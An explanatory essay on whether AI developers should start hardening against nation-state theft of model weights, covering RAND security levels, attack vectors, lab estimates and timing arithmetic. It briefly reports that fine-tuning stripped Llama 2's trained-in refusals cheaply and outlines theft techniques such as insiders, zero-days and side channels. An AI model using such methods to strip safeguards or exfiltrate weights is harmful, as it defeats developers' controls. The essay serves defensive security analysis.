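# Should AI developers harden against nation-state theft now? The debate under short AI timelines

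## Model weights, attackers and security levels

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Security researchers have warned for several years that a foreign intelligence service could break into one of these companies and copy its models. Hardening means changing computer systems, buildings, staffing and procedures to make such an attempt less likely to succeed. Hardening enough to stop a leading cyber power would be slow and expensive, and people who study the problem disagree about whether developers should begin now. Much of the disagreement is about how soon a model will exist whose theft by a state would do grave harm, and how long the defences take to build.

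### What a thief gets

The file to protect contains the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. After training, these numbers hold what the model has learned. They are stored mostly in data centres, although some copies were still on researchers' laptops in May 2025, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-lead of a task force on protecting AI from the most capable states.

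Most of the debate's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), a report for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND concentrated on weights because training a model costs far more than running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids paying for the data, chips and research needed to build an equal model from scratch. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which it may be possible to infer from the weights file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, describes what the thief gains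 as an "immediate, deployable capability".

The large size of the weights file favours the defender. Frontier models of the GPT-4 generation already took up terabytes, and a transfer of that size takes time, and network monitoring can detect it.

Developers restrain their models by training them to refuse certain requests and by surrounding them with filters, monitoring and the power to close a customer's account. The surrounding measures run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The trained-in refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, according to its director, Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish concedes that Llama 2 was not very capable,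 so the experiment is better evidence of what it costs to remove safeguards than of the harm that might follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, adds that a thief is not held back, as a legitimate developer is, by concerns about reputation, customers and courts.

A developer also cannot recall stolen weights or make them useless, as it could a stolen password by issuing a new one. It may not even notice the theft, because the original weights stay in place. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing the appearance of a Meta language model online in 2023 and a leaked model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Once weights circulate on a file-sharing network, no single party controls them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, makes this point about weights that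 developers publish on purpose, and notes that people who run a model on their own machines are also harder to monitor. A state that stole a model would presumably keep it secret instead of posting it, but the developer still couldn't retrieve it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (which presumably treats the earlier cases as leaks), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected a theft had already happened, though he offered no evidence of a particular one.

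### The RAND scales

RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the wider security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage, and held workshops where experts could debate the results in person.

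"Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also lists 38 attack vectors, the techniques a thief could use to reach the weights, in nine categories. They range from password guessing and bribery to armed break-in. The authors included a vector if they found a real case of it working, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that are not public. Experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim is an average tech company with only basic protection. The authors assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks, then adjusted the levels through further rounds of expert comment.

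The scores are rough blends of expert opinion. The authors call them a "center of mass" rather than mathematical averages, because some experts gave ranges or only words. A security level is therefore an organised expert judgement about what should suffice against a certain kind of attacker. The experts agreed less toward the state end of the scale.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed. An insider threat is a person with legitimate access, such as a disgruntled researcher, who steals or helps a thief; Thiergart would extend the term to AI models used inside the company. An air gap completely separates a computer or network from the internet and other outside networks. Confidential computing is a hardware technique that keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so that someone who controls the rest of the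 machine cannot read it.

Some attack vectors are cheap. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Lahav and Nevo, two of the RAND authors, describes a $180 USB cable that takes over a computer once somebody plugs it in. The cable has a wireless link, so it can reach a machine behind an air gap. Other vectors are realistic only for states. RAND's main text lists eight that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and likely feasible for OC4 or OC5 (its summary has "about a dozen"). States also have better supplies of zero-days. Chinese law, for instance, obliges anyone with a presence in the country to report them to the government quickly, and Lahav and Nevo say the government passes them on to its own hackers.

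Computers give off electromagnetic radiation, which an eavesdropper can analyse to learn what is inside the machine. A researcher published this in 1985, but many governments had been doing it since the Second World War. Lahav and Nevo infer from this that states probably have methods today that defenders have not heard of. That extrapolation seems fair, and it makes it hard to know when a defence against a top state is complete. Nevo and colleagues write that, in most cases, vulnerability to just one vector can compromise an organisation's security, and heavy spending on software security does not protect against a bribed employee.

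Each security level has the same number as the attackers it should stop, so one table can show both scales. The figures for people, time and money are rough upper limits for a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them unchanged in 2026. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the last column gives a few examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget | Who this includes | Some of what the level adds |
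|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, standard commercial security tools |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
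| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources and more access | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider threat programme, copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
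| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | Completely isolated network for the weights, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

The budget ceiling rises a millionfold from SL1 to SL5, but this understates the gap between attackers because the budget covers only the team's spending on the one operation. A leading state also has legal cover, the means to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access built up over decades.

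SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by foreign governments, and differ largely in how much the government wants the target. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a few at OC5. Ladish says SL4 might be enough for a company that is, for example, number 400 on China's list of priorities. He expects leading AI companies to be near the top, so he thinks they need SL5.

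The definitions are also more hedged at higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations aimed at it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first attempt to turn the top level into a standard for AI data centres, retains the word "plausibly".

The levels contain 167 recommended measures. RAND offers them as benchmarks for judging roughly where a security team stands, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that parts of it were years away. Companies use the levels anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports, for example, that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection "generally aligned" with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending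 on what a model can do.

### Where developers stand

Developers disclose little about their security levels, so nearly every figure is an estimate. In February 2024, Ladish offered an "informed guess" that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and had talked with the researchers who wrote RAND's report, but he was an outsider by then, and RAND had published only a ten-page interim version.

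Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might have started on SL4 measures and some others were much lower, but pointed out that no company states such things publicly. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives more detailed guesses. It puts OpenAI slightly above SL2 and finds Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible. xAI claimed its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state thief, which is roughly what SL3 means, but the post calls this very implausible.

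The estimates from 2026 cluster around SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from that year, describes frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some SL4-type measures. Anthropic, for instance, lets only approved programs run and caps how much data can leave its network, although it enforces the cap in the network and SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. The essay also lists lapses that fit poorly with a high rating. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The essay reports that the group used the model, but reports no loss of weights.

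The newest estimate comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which summarises the same story, places both below SL3. The two people are anonymous, but security reviews are better evidence than an outsider's guess.

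These numbers come from different people with different evidence, so they don't show much of a trend, though the people who gave them agree that no developer has reached SL4 as a whole. Security can also worsen while the number stays the same, because RAND ties each level to a class of attackers, and attackers improve. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. If AI gives a ten-person gang tools that once took a state to build, measures that earned SL3 in 2024 may no longer earn it.

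Leading developers can probably stop many criminals but probably not a determined government, and the dispute is about what to do next. Some researchers and forecasters think that AI able to do most AI research, or something comparably powerful, is likely within a few years (the short-timelines view). RAND suggested that defences against the most capable states might take about five years, so they conclude that the slow parts of the work must start at once. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise and fall behind their rivals if they alone pay for protection. Others expect slower progress, or doubt that SL5 is reachable or worth the money and the slower research, and would raise security in stages as models and threats develop. Both sides can find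 support in RAND's advice. It generally recommends that a developer put mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next, but a developer that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to identify the measures that take longest and begin them in parallel.

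## The argument for starting now, premise by premise

The argument for starting now has five premises, which its advocates rarely state together. Anyone who rejects one of them has a reason to wait. The sections named in brackets evaluate each premise.

1. A model worth stealing may exist within a few years ("How soon the protection will be needed").
2. Full protection against the most capable states takes longer than that to build ("How long nation-state protection is said to take" and "Which measures are quick and which take years").
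3. A capable state would try to steal the model and would succeed against present defences ('What "secure against a nation state" means').
4. The theft would do grave harm that is hard to reverse ("The theft of a model in the AI 2027 scenario", about a forecast written as a story, and "What hardening protects if capabilities leak in other ways").
5. Early work lowers the risk at a bearable cost ("The case for staged investment").

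If all five hold, developers should start the slow parts of the work now.

The first premise is only that such a model "may" exist soon. On this view, hardening is a kind of insurance, so a moderate chance of needing it early can be enough to justify it, if it is not too expensive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay whose security chapter is titled *Lock Down the Labs*. He had criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In April 2025 *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, made a similar case. The Harrises had spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers.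 Most of the interviewees are anonymous and the published text has many redactions, so outsiders cannot check some of its most striking claims.

### Why the work might not be able to wait

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people, was a real possibility within three or four years. He also wrote that securing the weights probably takes "many years of lead times", because it requires new hardware, a radically different design for computing clusters, and several rounds of trial and correction. He doesn't say how many years, but his argument holds only if it is more than three or four. The main estimate from elsewhere is RAND's suggestion of about five.

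Harris and Harris explain why some protections have to be planned early. A data centre can take well over a year to build, and some protections against eavesdropping on its electromagnetic emissions depend on design choices, such as the distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment. The owner probably can't add these protections afterwards. Hardware security features can't be added to a finished chip either, and in early 2025 manufacturers were already settling the designs of the AI chips that would fill data centres from 2026 onwards.

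The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power and keep running when the server is off. Whoever controls one of these chips has privileged access to the server. Harris and Harris think it would take years to move production of such parts to the United States or its allies. This is good evidence that some security measures are slow, but whether they are slower than AI progress depends on the forecast.

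Within two months of Aschenbrenner's forecast, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI companies have since forecast short timelines themselves. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor. They consider a lab approaching fully automated AI research a primary use case for SL5.

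Companies have commercial reasons to talk up their progress, but a developer that believes its own forecast can hardly plan its security around a slower one. One of Aschenbrenner's better points is that the labs were reportedly planning chip purchases that made sense only if AGI was close, while protecting their secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up. The Institute for Security and Technology combines the first two premises in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, where it expects automated AI research to arrive before SL5 on the default path.

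### Whether a state would try, and what it would gain

States have often stolen guarded secrets. Ladish points to the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone, and China still stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from them to others. An insider may not need sophisticated tools. Aschenbrenner cites the indictment of a Google engineer who pasted AI code into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to an outside account. Aschenbrenner thinks that Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, and that it caught the engineer only because he was careless in other ways.

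Neither case involved the weights of a leading model. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that state actors were regularly stealing such weights, but nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft, so the claim depends on anonymous sources.

More recent evidence shows how much Chinese companies want American capabilities. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six of them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies used the material for distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation doesn't require stealing the weights, so the advisory is better evidence of motive than of a state's readiness to break in. Distillation also gives a rival another way to get some of what it wants, which makes the weights somewhat less worth stealing.

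The claim that a state would succeed is probably the least disputed part of the argument. No published estimate puts any developer at SL4 as a whole, and attackers much weaker than a state have broken in. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recalls that a start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Copying terabytes of weights unnoticed would take further steps, but a state could devote far more people and time to them.

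Aschenbrenner concedes that the theft of GPT-4 would have done little harm. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just as such models start to speed up the development of their successors. Even a thief that had been far behind could then run the same process, and the American lead would vanish. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none, because each side would be afraid to pause. Ladish adds that an actor willing to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it.

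The value of a stolen AI researcher depends largely on computing power, because the thief gets only a file and needs chips to run many copies of it and to carry out the experiments they propose. If China were short of chips, the theft would bring it less than Aschenbrenner fears. He answers that China may be able to build power plants and data centres faster than the United States, so it could win even if its models were only as good. He also worries about Russia, Iran and North Korea. Harris and Harris suggest that Russia lacks the hardware and talent to train a frontier model but may have enough infrastructure to run a stolen one.

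### Why early work might be worth its cost

Strict security slows research, and Aschenbrenner has two replies to people who think the slowdown isn't worth it. One is that the tradeoff is different for a company than for the country. A measure that slows one lab by 10% hurts it against its rivals, but if every lab accepts the same slowdown, the country keeps its lead and advances at 90% of the speed. He compares this with having no lead because everything leaks immediately. The comparison is too favourable to his argument, since it assumes that security stops all leaks and that nothing stays secret without it. A realistic comparison would be between two partial rates of leakage. The 10% figure is also only an illustration.

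His other reply seems stronger to me than it may first appear.

He argues that governments will eventually require security against nation-state theft, and that a lab that has to adopt it all at once will lose far more time than one that has built up to it. A developer that expects this requirement therefore has some reason to start early, even if it cares only about speed.

Harris and Harris say that the money would not be wasted even if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task) turned out to be decades away. Demand for running AI models is already huge, and extra data centres, chips and power would serve it more cheaply, much as the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com boom later carried the modern internet. This argument is plausible for capacity but less so for security, because if no state ever makes a serious attempt at theft, shielded walls and intensive staff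 vetting will have cost a lot and returned little. Harris and Harris acknowledge elsewhere that falling behind because of burdensome security would be as bad as falling behind because of theft, and they want the government to help pay for tools that make secure work easier.

Aschenbrenner also cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements on graphite, a material that could moderate a nuclear reaction. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against, and the German bomb project turned to heavy water. The example shows that early secrecy can matter a great deal. But withholding a paper takes almost no money or time, so the example is weak evidence on whether to begin an expensive construction project years ahead.

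### How urgent, and whose job

RAND's call is the most cautious of the early ones because it is conditional. RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI systems rapidly become more capable over the next few years, sufficient security will require investments "starting today" that go well beyond the default trajectory. It did not predict such rapid progress, and it noted a lively debate about how far different models need securing, if at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are similarly careful about algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They advise organisations that might eventually need the top security levels to plan now for the items that take longest, but they decline to judge whether the trade-offs are worth it.

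Aschenbrenner wanted a "crash effort" in two stages. He argued that labs should immediately become able to resist ordinary economic espionage, which he thought private companies could manage, and then adopt much more intense measures over the next couple of years. He thought there was time for this because the Chinese government had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and was not trying its hardest. He considered protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent than protecting weights, and predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

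Harris and Harris wrote that the United States might have to start building a secure data centre within months. But they suggested beginning with prototypes as small as one chip or a group of eight, which experts could attack and improve before anyone built at full scale. Harjas goes furthest, arguing that the United States should not let its labs advance frontier AI at all until they can withstand state hackers.

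Advocates also disagree about who should do the work. RAND addressed its measures to the companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise starts with them, and recommends stronger protection first for the riskiest models they use internally, with a minimum standard that would stop OC4 attackers.

Ladish doubts that companies can reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. Hiring laws limit how closely they can screen staff, and the best way to test a defence against a state is to have state-level hackers attack it. He would not leave the work to the government alone, because most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies and he fears a government monopoly on the technology.

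Aschenbrenner relies on a security expert's estimate that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it would probably succeed despite an all-out private effort to protect them. By the same estimate, only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. Harris and Harris also plan for a government-backed project, which would include operations to disrupt rival projects abroad.

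More recent proposals give the government a large role without necessarily having it run the labs. *After Mythos* (Rosen and Covino, 2026) asks the White House to speed up standards for high-security data centres and to launch a small pilot to test what advanced measures cost and whether they work. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urges Washington to treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision, and Nevo proposes a national sprint.

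The disagreement about who should act also affects the timing. If only a government can vet the staff and test the defences, the time the work takes includes the wait for political agreement.

### The timing rule

Two quantities decide whether protection arrives in time. The need date is the date by which a model exists whose theft by a state would do grave harm. Lead time is the time from deciding on a security measure to having it working. Work begun today is ready in time only if the lead time is no longer than the time to the need date. If L is the lead time and N is the time from now to the need date, the condition is

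L ≤ N.

A developer that waits for a time d before starting will finish in time only if d + L ≤ N. Nobody knows N, so the useful quantity is the probability of finishing late, P(N < d + L).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose full protection takes four years. One forecaster expects fast progress and another expects slower progress. The table gives the chance each assigns to the need date falling in each of four periods.

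| Need date | Faster forecast | Slower forecast | Work begun now | Work begun in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 20% | 5% | Too late | Too late |
| Years 2 to 4 | 25% | 10% | Too late | Too late |
| Years 4 to 6 | 25% | 15% | Ready | Too late |
| Later | 30% | 70% | Ready | Ready |

On the faster forecast, starting now is too late in 45% of cases (20% + 25%), and starting in two years is too late in 70%. On the slower forecast, the figures are 15% and 30%.

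The two-year delay raises the risk of finishing late by 25 percentage points under the faster forecast and by 15 under the slower one. Each increase equals the chance that the need date falls in years 4 to 6, because a four-year project will miss any earlier date even if it starts today. Someone who became certain that the need date was less than two years away would therefore have no reason to begin the four-year project and every reason to take measures that can be finished quickly. Harris and Harris similarly say that parts of their infrastructure programme might not matter if superintelligence arrives within about two years.

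The slower forecaster may still have good reason to start now. If H is the harm that timely protection is expected to prevent, allowing for the chance that a state attempts theft and succeeds, and C is the extra cost of starting two years sooner, then starting now is worthwhile when C is less than 0.25 × H on the faster forecast, or less than 0.15 × H on the slower one. Two people could therefore agree about what to do despite having quite different timelines, or disagree despite sharing one because they estimate H or C differently.

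The example's largest simplification is that it treats protection as all or nothing. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the level of security matters even when a company can't withstand top cyber operations. An expert told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years. If it took two years, starting now would be too late in only 20% of cases on the faster forecast and 5% on the slower one, although the protection would be weaker.

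The argument also assumes that the finished defences work, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about this. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, in which case developers have little left to build. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, starting early would achieve very little.

The lead time might not stay at four years, either. If better tools or finished standards cut it to two, a project begun two years from now would finish at the same time as a four-year project begun now. But waiting could also make the work slower, for example if developers meanwhile fill new data centres with equipment that they later have to replace.

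The date by which security is needed can also move. Algorithmic insights may need protection years before weights do, and a developer can postpone the date for weights by not building the dangerous model. Aschenbrenner expects an unprepared lab to have to choose between pressing ahead with a model it can't protect and waiting while its lead shrinks, and Harjas thinks labs should wait.

Finally, the person who waits two years learns something, and may find out which forecast was more accurate. That knowledge is useful only if it comes early enough. Warning time is the interval between a signal that stronger security will be needed and the need date. A developer that waits for the signal before starting work will be ready only if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time.

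## What "secure against a nation state" means

How long protection takes to build depends on how much protection the builder wants. People in this debate usually call the goal SL5 or security against nation states, and treat the two as the same. At least three definitions of these terms are in use, and they appear to differ several-fold in the risk of theft they allow.

### Three definitions

RAND requires only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the top-priority state operations aimed at it. The definition gives no probability or time limit. "Most" could mean 51% of operations or 95%, and "could plausibly be claimed" weakens the requirement further, because a plausible claim can be wrong.

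Writers tend to drop these hedges. Even RAND's one-line summary in the same report describes an SL5 system simply as protected from such operations. Thiergart and colleagues leave out "most". The Institute for Security and Technology describes SL5 as security "capable of withstanding" the most capable states.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, replaces the hedges with numbers. Its top security level for model weights requires a 95% chance of defeating an OC5 attempt to steal them in under two months.

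The third definition comes from an online discussion of what AI companies should do once AI speeds up their research tenfold. One participant wanted an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. "Top-priority" meant one of the three cyberattacks that China cared about most that year.

Dean presents his levels as an extension of RAND's, and the forum participant said SL5 roughly corresponded to the 80 to 90% figure. Both apparently thought they were making RAND's definition more precise.

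### The definitions on one scale

If the defence has the same independent chance p of holding in each two-month period, the chance that it holds for two years, or twelve periods, is p¹². Dean's 95% over two months becomes 0.95¹², or about 54%, over two years. The forum participant's 80% over two years requires 0.80^(1/12), or about 98.2%, in each two-month period, and 90% over two years requires about 99.1%.

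RAND gives no number to convert, so the table's first row is based on one possible reading, in which "most" means just over half and an operation lasts two years.

| Definition | Holds for two months | Holds for two years | Time until theft becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, with "most" read as just over half | 94.4% | 50% | 2 years |
| Dean | 95% | 54% | 2 years and 3 months |
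| Forum participant, lower figure | 98.2% | 80% | About 6 years |
| Forum participant, upper figure | 99.1% | 90% | About 13 years |

On this scale, Dean accepts a 5% chance of theft every two months, and the forum participant accepts 0.9 to 1.8%, about a sixth to a third as much. Over two years, Dean's 95% gives only a slightly better than even chance of avoiding theft, although it sounds like the strictest of the numbers.

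Dean's wording also allows another reading, which reverses the ranking and makes his standard stricter than the forum participant's. He keeps RAND's description of an OC5 attacker, who may spend several years on one operation, so the two months might be the time the thief has to copy the file at the end of a much longer effort. His figures for 2027 fit this reading, because he expects weights of 10 terabytes in April and lists the required transfer rate as 5 terabytes a month, which gives a copying time of two months. If the 95% covers the whole operation, it should not be multiplied by itself twelve times.

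The definitions also cover different assets. RAND's levels cover only weights. Dean has a separate scale for algorithmic secrets. At its top level, an OC5 attacker gets no more than a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes of insights from the past month. Thiergart and colleagues include research software and the models' inputs and outputs, and they want to prevent sabotage as well as theft, so a developer could meet RAND's version of SL5 without meeting theirs.

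### Why the periods are not independent

A real attacker can carry access over from one two-month period to the next. RAND says most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and a spy on the staff in March will probably still be there in May. In Dean's forecast, China keeps one spy inside the leading American company until August 2027. He also polled a small group at a security forecasting session. They gave about even odds that a group of 200 top researchers on a US government project would include a spy or a coerced person, even if the researchers were selected to avoid this.

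The error from assuming independence could go either way. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that gives the attacker a 50% chance of success in each two-month period. Without the flaw, the attacker always fails. The defence then has a 95% chance of holding for two months, as Dean requires, and a 90% chance of holding for two years. The total risk can't exceed the 10% chance that the flaw exists, so extra time adds little.

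Now suppose the chance of theft rises over time, from 5% in the first two-month period to 6% in the second and so on up to 16% in the twelfth. The defence again has a 95% chance of holding for the first two months, but only about a 26% chance of holding for two years. This seems closer to RAND's description of an OC5 operation, in which a large team works on the target for years. A defender that keeps finding and removing the attacker's footholds would raise the two-year figure.

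More than one state may attempt a theft. RAND cautions that its feasibility scores are for a single operation, and that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If three states each tried once, independently, a system with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt would have a 73% chance of stopping all three. With an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, it would have about a 50% chance of stopping all three.

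A developer could not measure any of these probabilities from its own record. Even if a company faced a full-strength attempt every two months, noticed every theft, and could treat the periods as independent, it would need nearly ten years without a loss to be 95% confident that it met the 95% standard. For the forum participant's upper figure, it would need about 57 years. In practice, the numbers reflect how confident experts are in a design.

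### Whether anyone can reach the goal

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed mostly about details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 was enough against any attacker to thinking no level of security was enough against OC5. RAND doesn't report how many experts held either view.

Part of the disagreement was about what states can do. The experts gave similar answers about ordinary digital break-ins but different ones about states' large stocks of zero-days and about side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from things like a machine's emissions or timing. Few people have first-hand knowledge of these methods, and many who do presumably can't discuss it, so further public debate may not bring the two camps much closer.

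They also disagreed about which defences are worthwhile. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with authorised access to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic could interact with the weights in late 2024, so the cut would change how nearly everyone there works. The experts were similarly divided over limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered these limits extremely useful and cheap, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

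RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" is narrower than the pessimists' view. Many of the SL5 measures did not exist in 2024, but RAND left out any that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. RAND was therefore describing a large engineering job that it thought would probably need help from the national security community.

Thiergart and colleagues, who go into more detail, are less sure that engineering is enough. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government involvement, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, developers would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites. They also want developers to screen incoming data for hidden attacks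 on the models, and say that fully addressing this threat will take research breakthroughs, the timing of which is hard to predict.

The answer also depends on how the developer uses the model. Thiergart and colleagues describe a network cut off from the outside world, for developing, training and internally using a model. RAND thought in 2024 that serving a model to customers at SL5 needed more research and development, though it has since designed a secure facility for running models. A company might therefore be able to protect an unreleased AI that does research long before it could protect a product. But if it also served the same model to the public from ordinary data centres, a thief could steal the weights from those instead.

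### Inadequate substitutes and partial protection

In the same online discussion, a commenter who had worked in formal security rejected the 80 to 90% target. The commenter first took "top three" to mean the three highest priorities of the entire Chinese state, alongside its own survival, and called protection against such an effort impossible. The commenter also said that RAND's list omitted several standard spying techniques. After the other participant explained that "top three" meant the top three cyberattacks of the year, the commenter still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use for two years.

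The commenter's other objection was about how organisations respond to security advice. In the commenter's experience, when specialists tell a client that only one approach will give the assurance it wants, the client refuses, then usually adopts something deeply inadequate and pretends it is equivalent. The commenter saw the beginnings of this in RAND's own list, which includes the SL5 measure "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", although a completely isolated network would have no external connections to limit. The commenter leaned towards preparing for the aftermath of a theft, but doubted that companies would do this either, because they would first have to accept that their defences will probably fail.

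Anthropic's record gives this objection some support, because the company lowered a standard much easier than SL5 while under deadline. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety plans, points out that Anthropic does not claim its ASL-3 standard, which it applies to its more capable models, would stop state programmes that specifically target the company. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported that Anthropic still narrowed the standard about a week before announcing ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It no longer had to stop an employee from stealing weights if that employee had any access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt doubted this.

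When it revised its safety policy in February, however, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it could have defined its higher security levels in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. It cited RAND's "currently not possible" and separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The commenter was right that a company would not take on such requirements by itself, but Anthropic admitted the gap between its plans and its recommendations. In a November 2024 workshop poll that Dean reports, 17 of 27 participants agreed that no AI company would voluntarily and successfully implement SL5 without strong legal pressure and government assistance.

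The best reply is that protection can be worth having even if a determined state might eventually get through. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, makes this case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, although he was not answering the commenter. He grants that attackers have enormous resources and need to succeed only once. He would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets and concentrate on making model weights cost much more to steal than to recreate. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which states have guarded well enough that building one makes more sense than stealing one.

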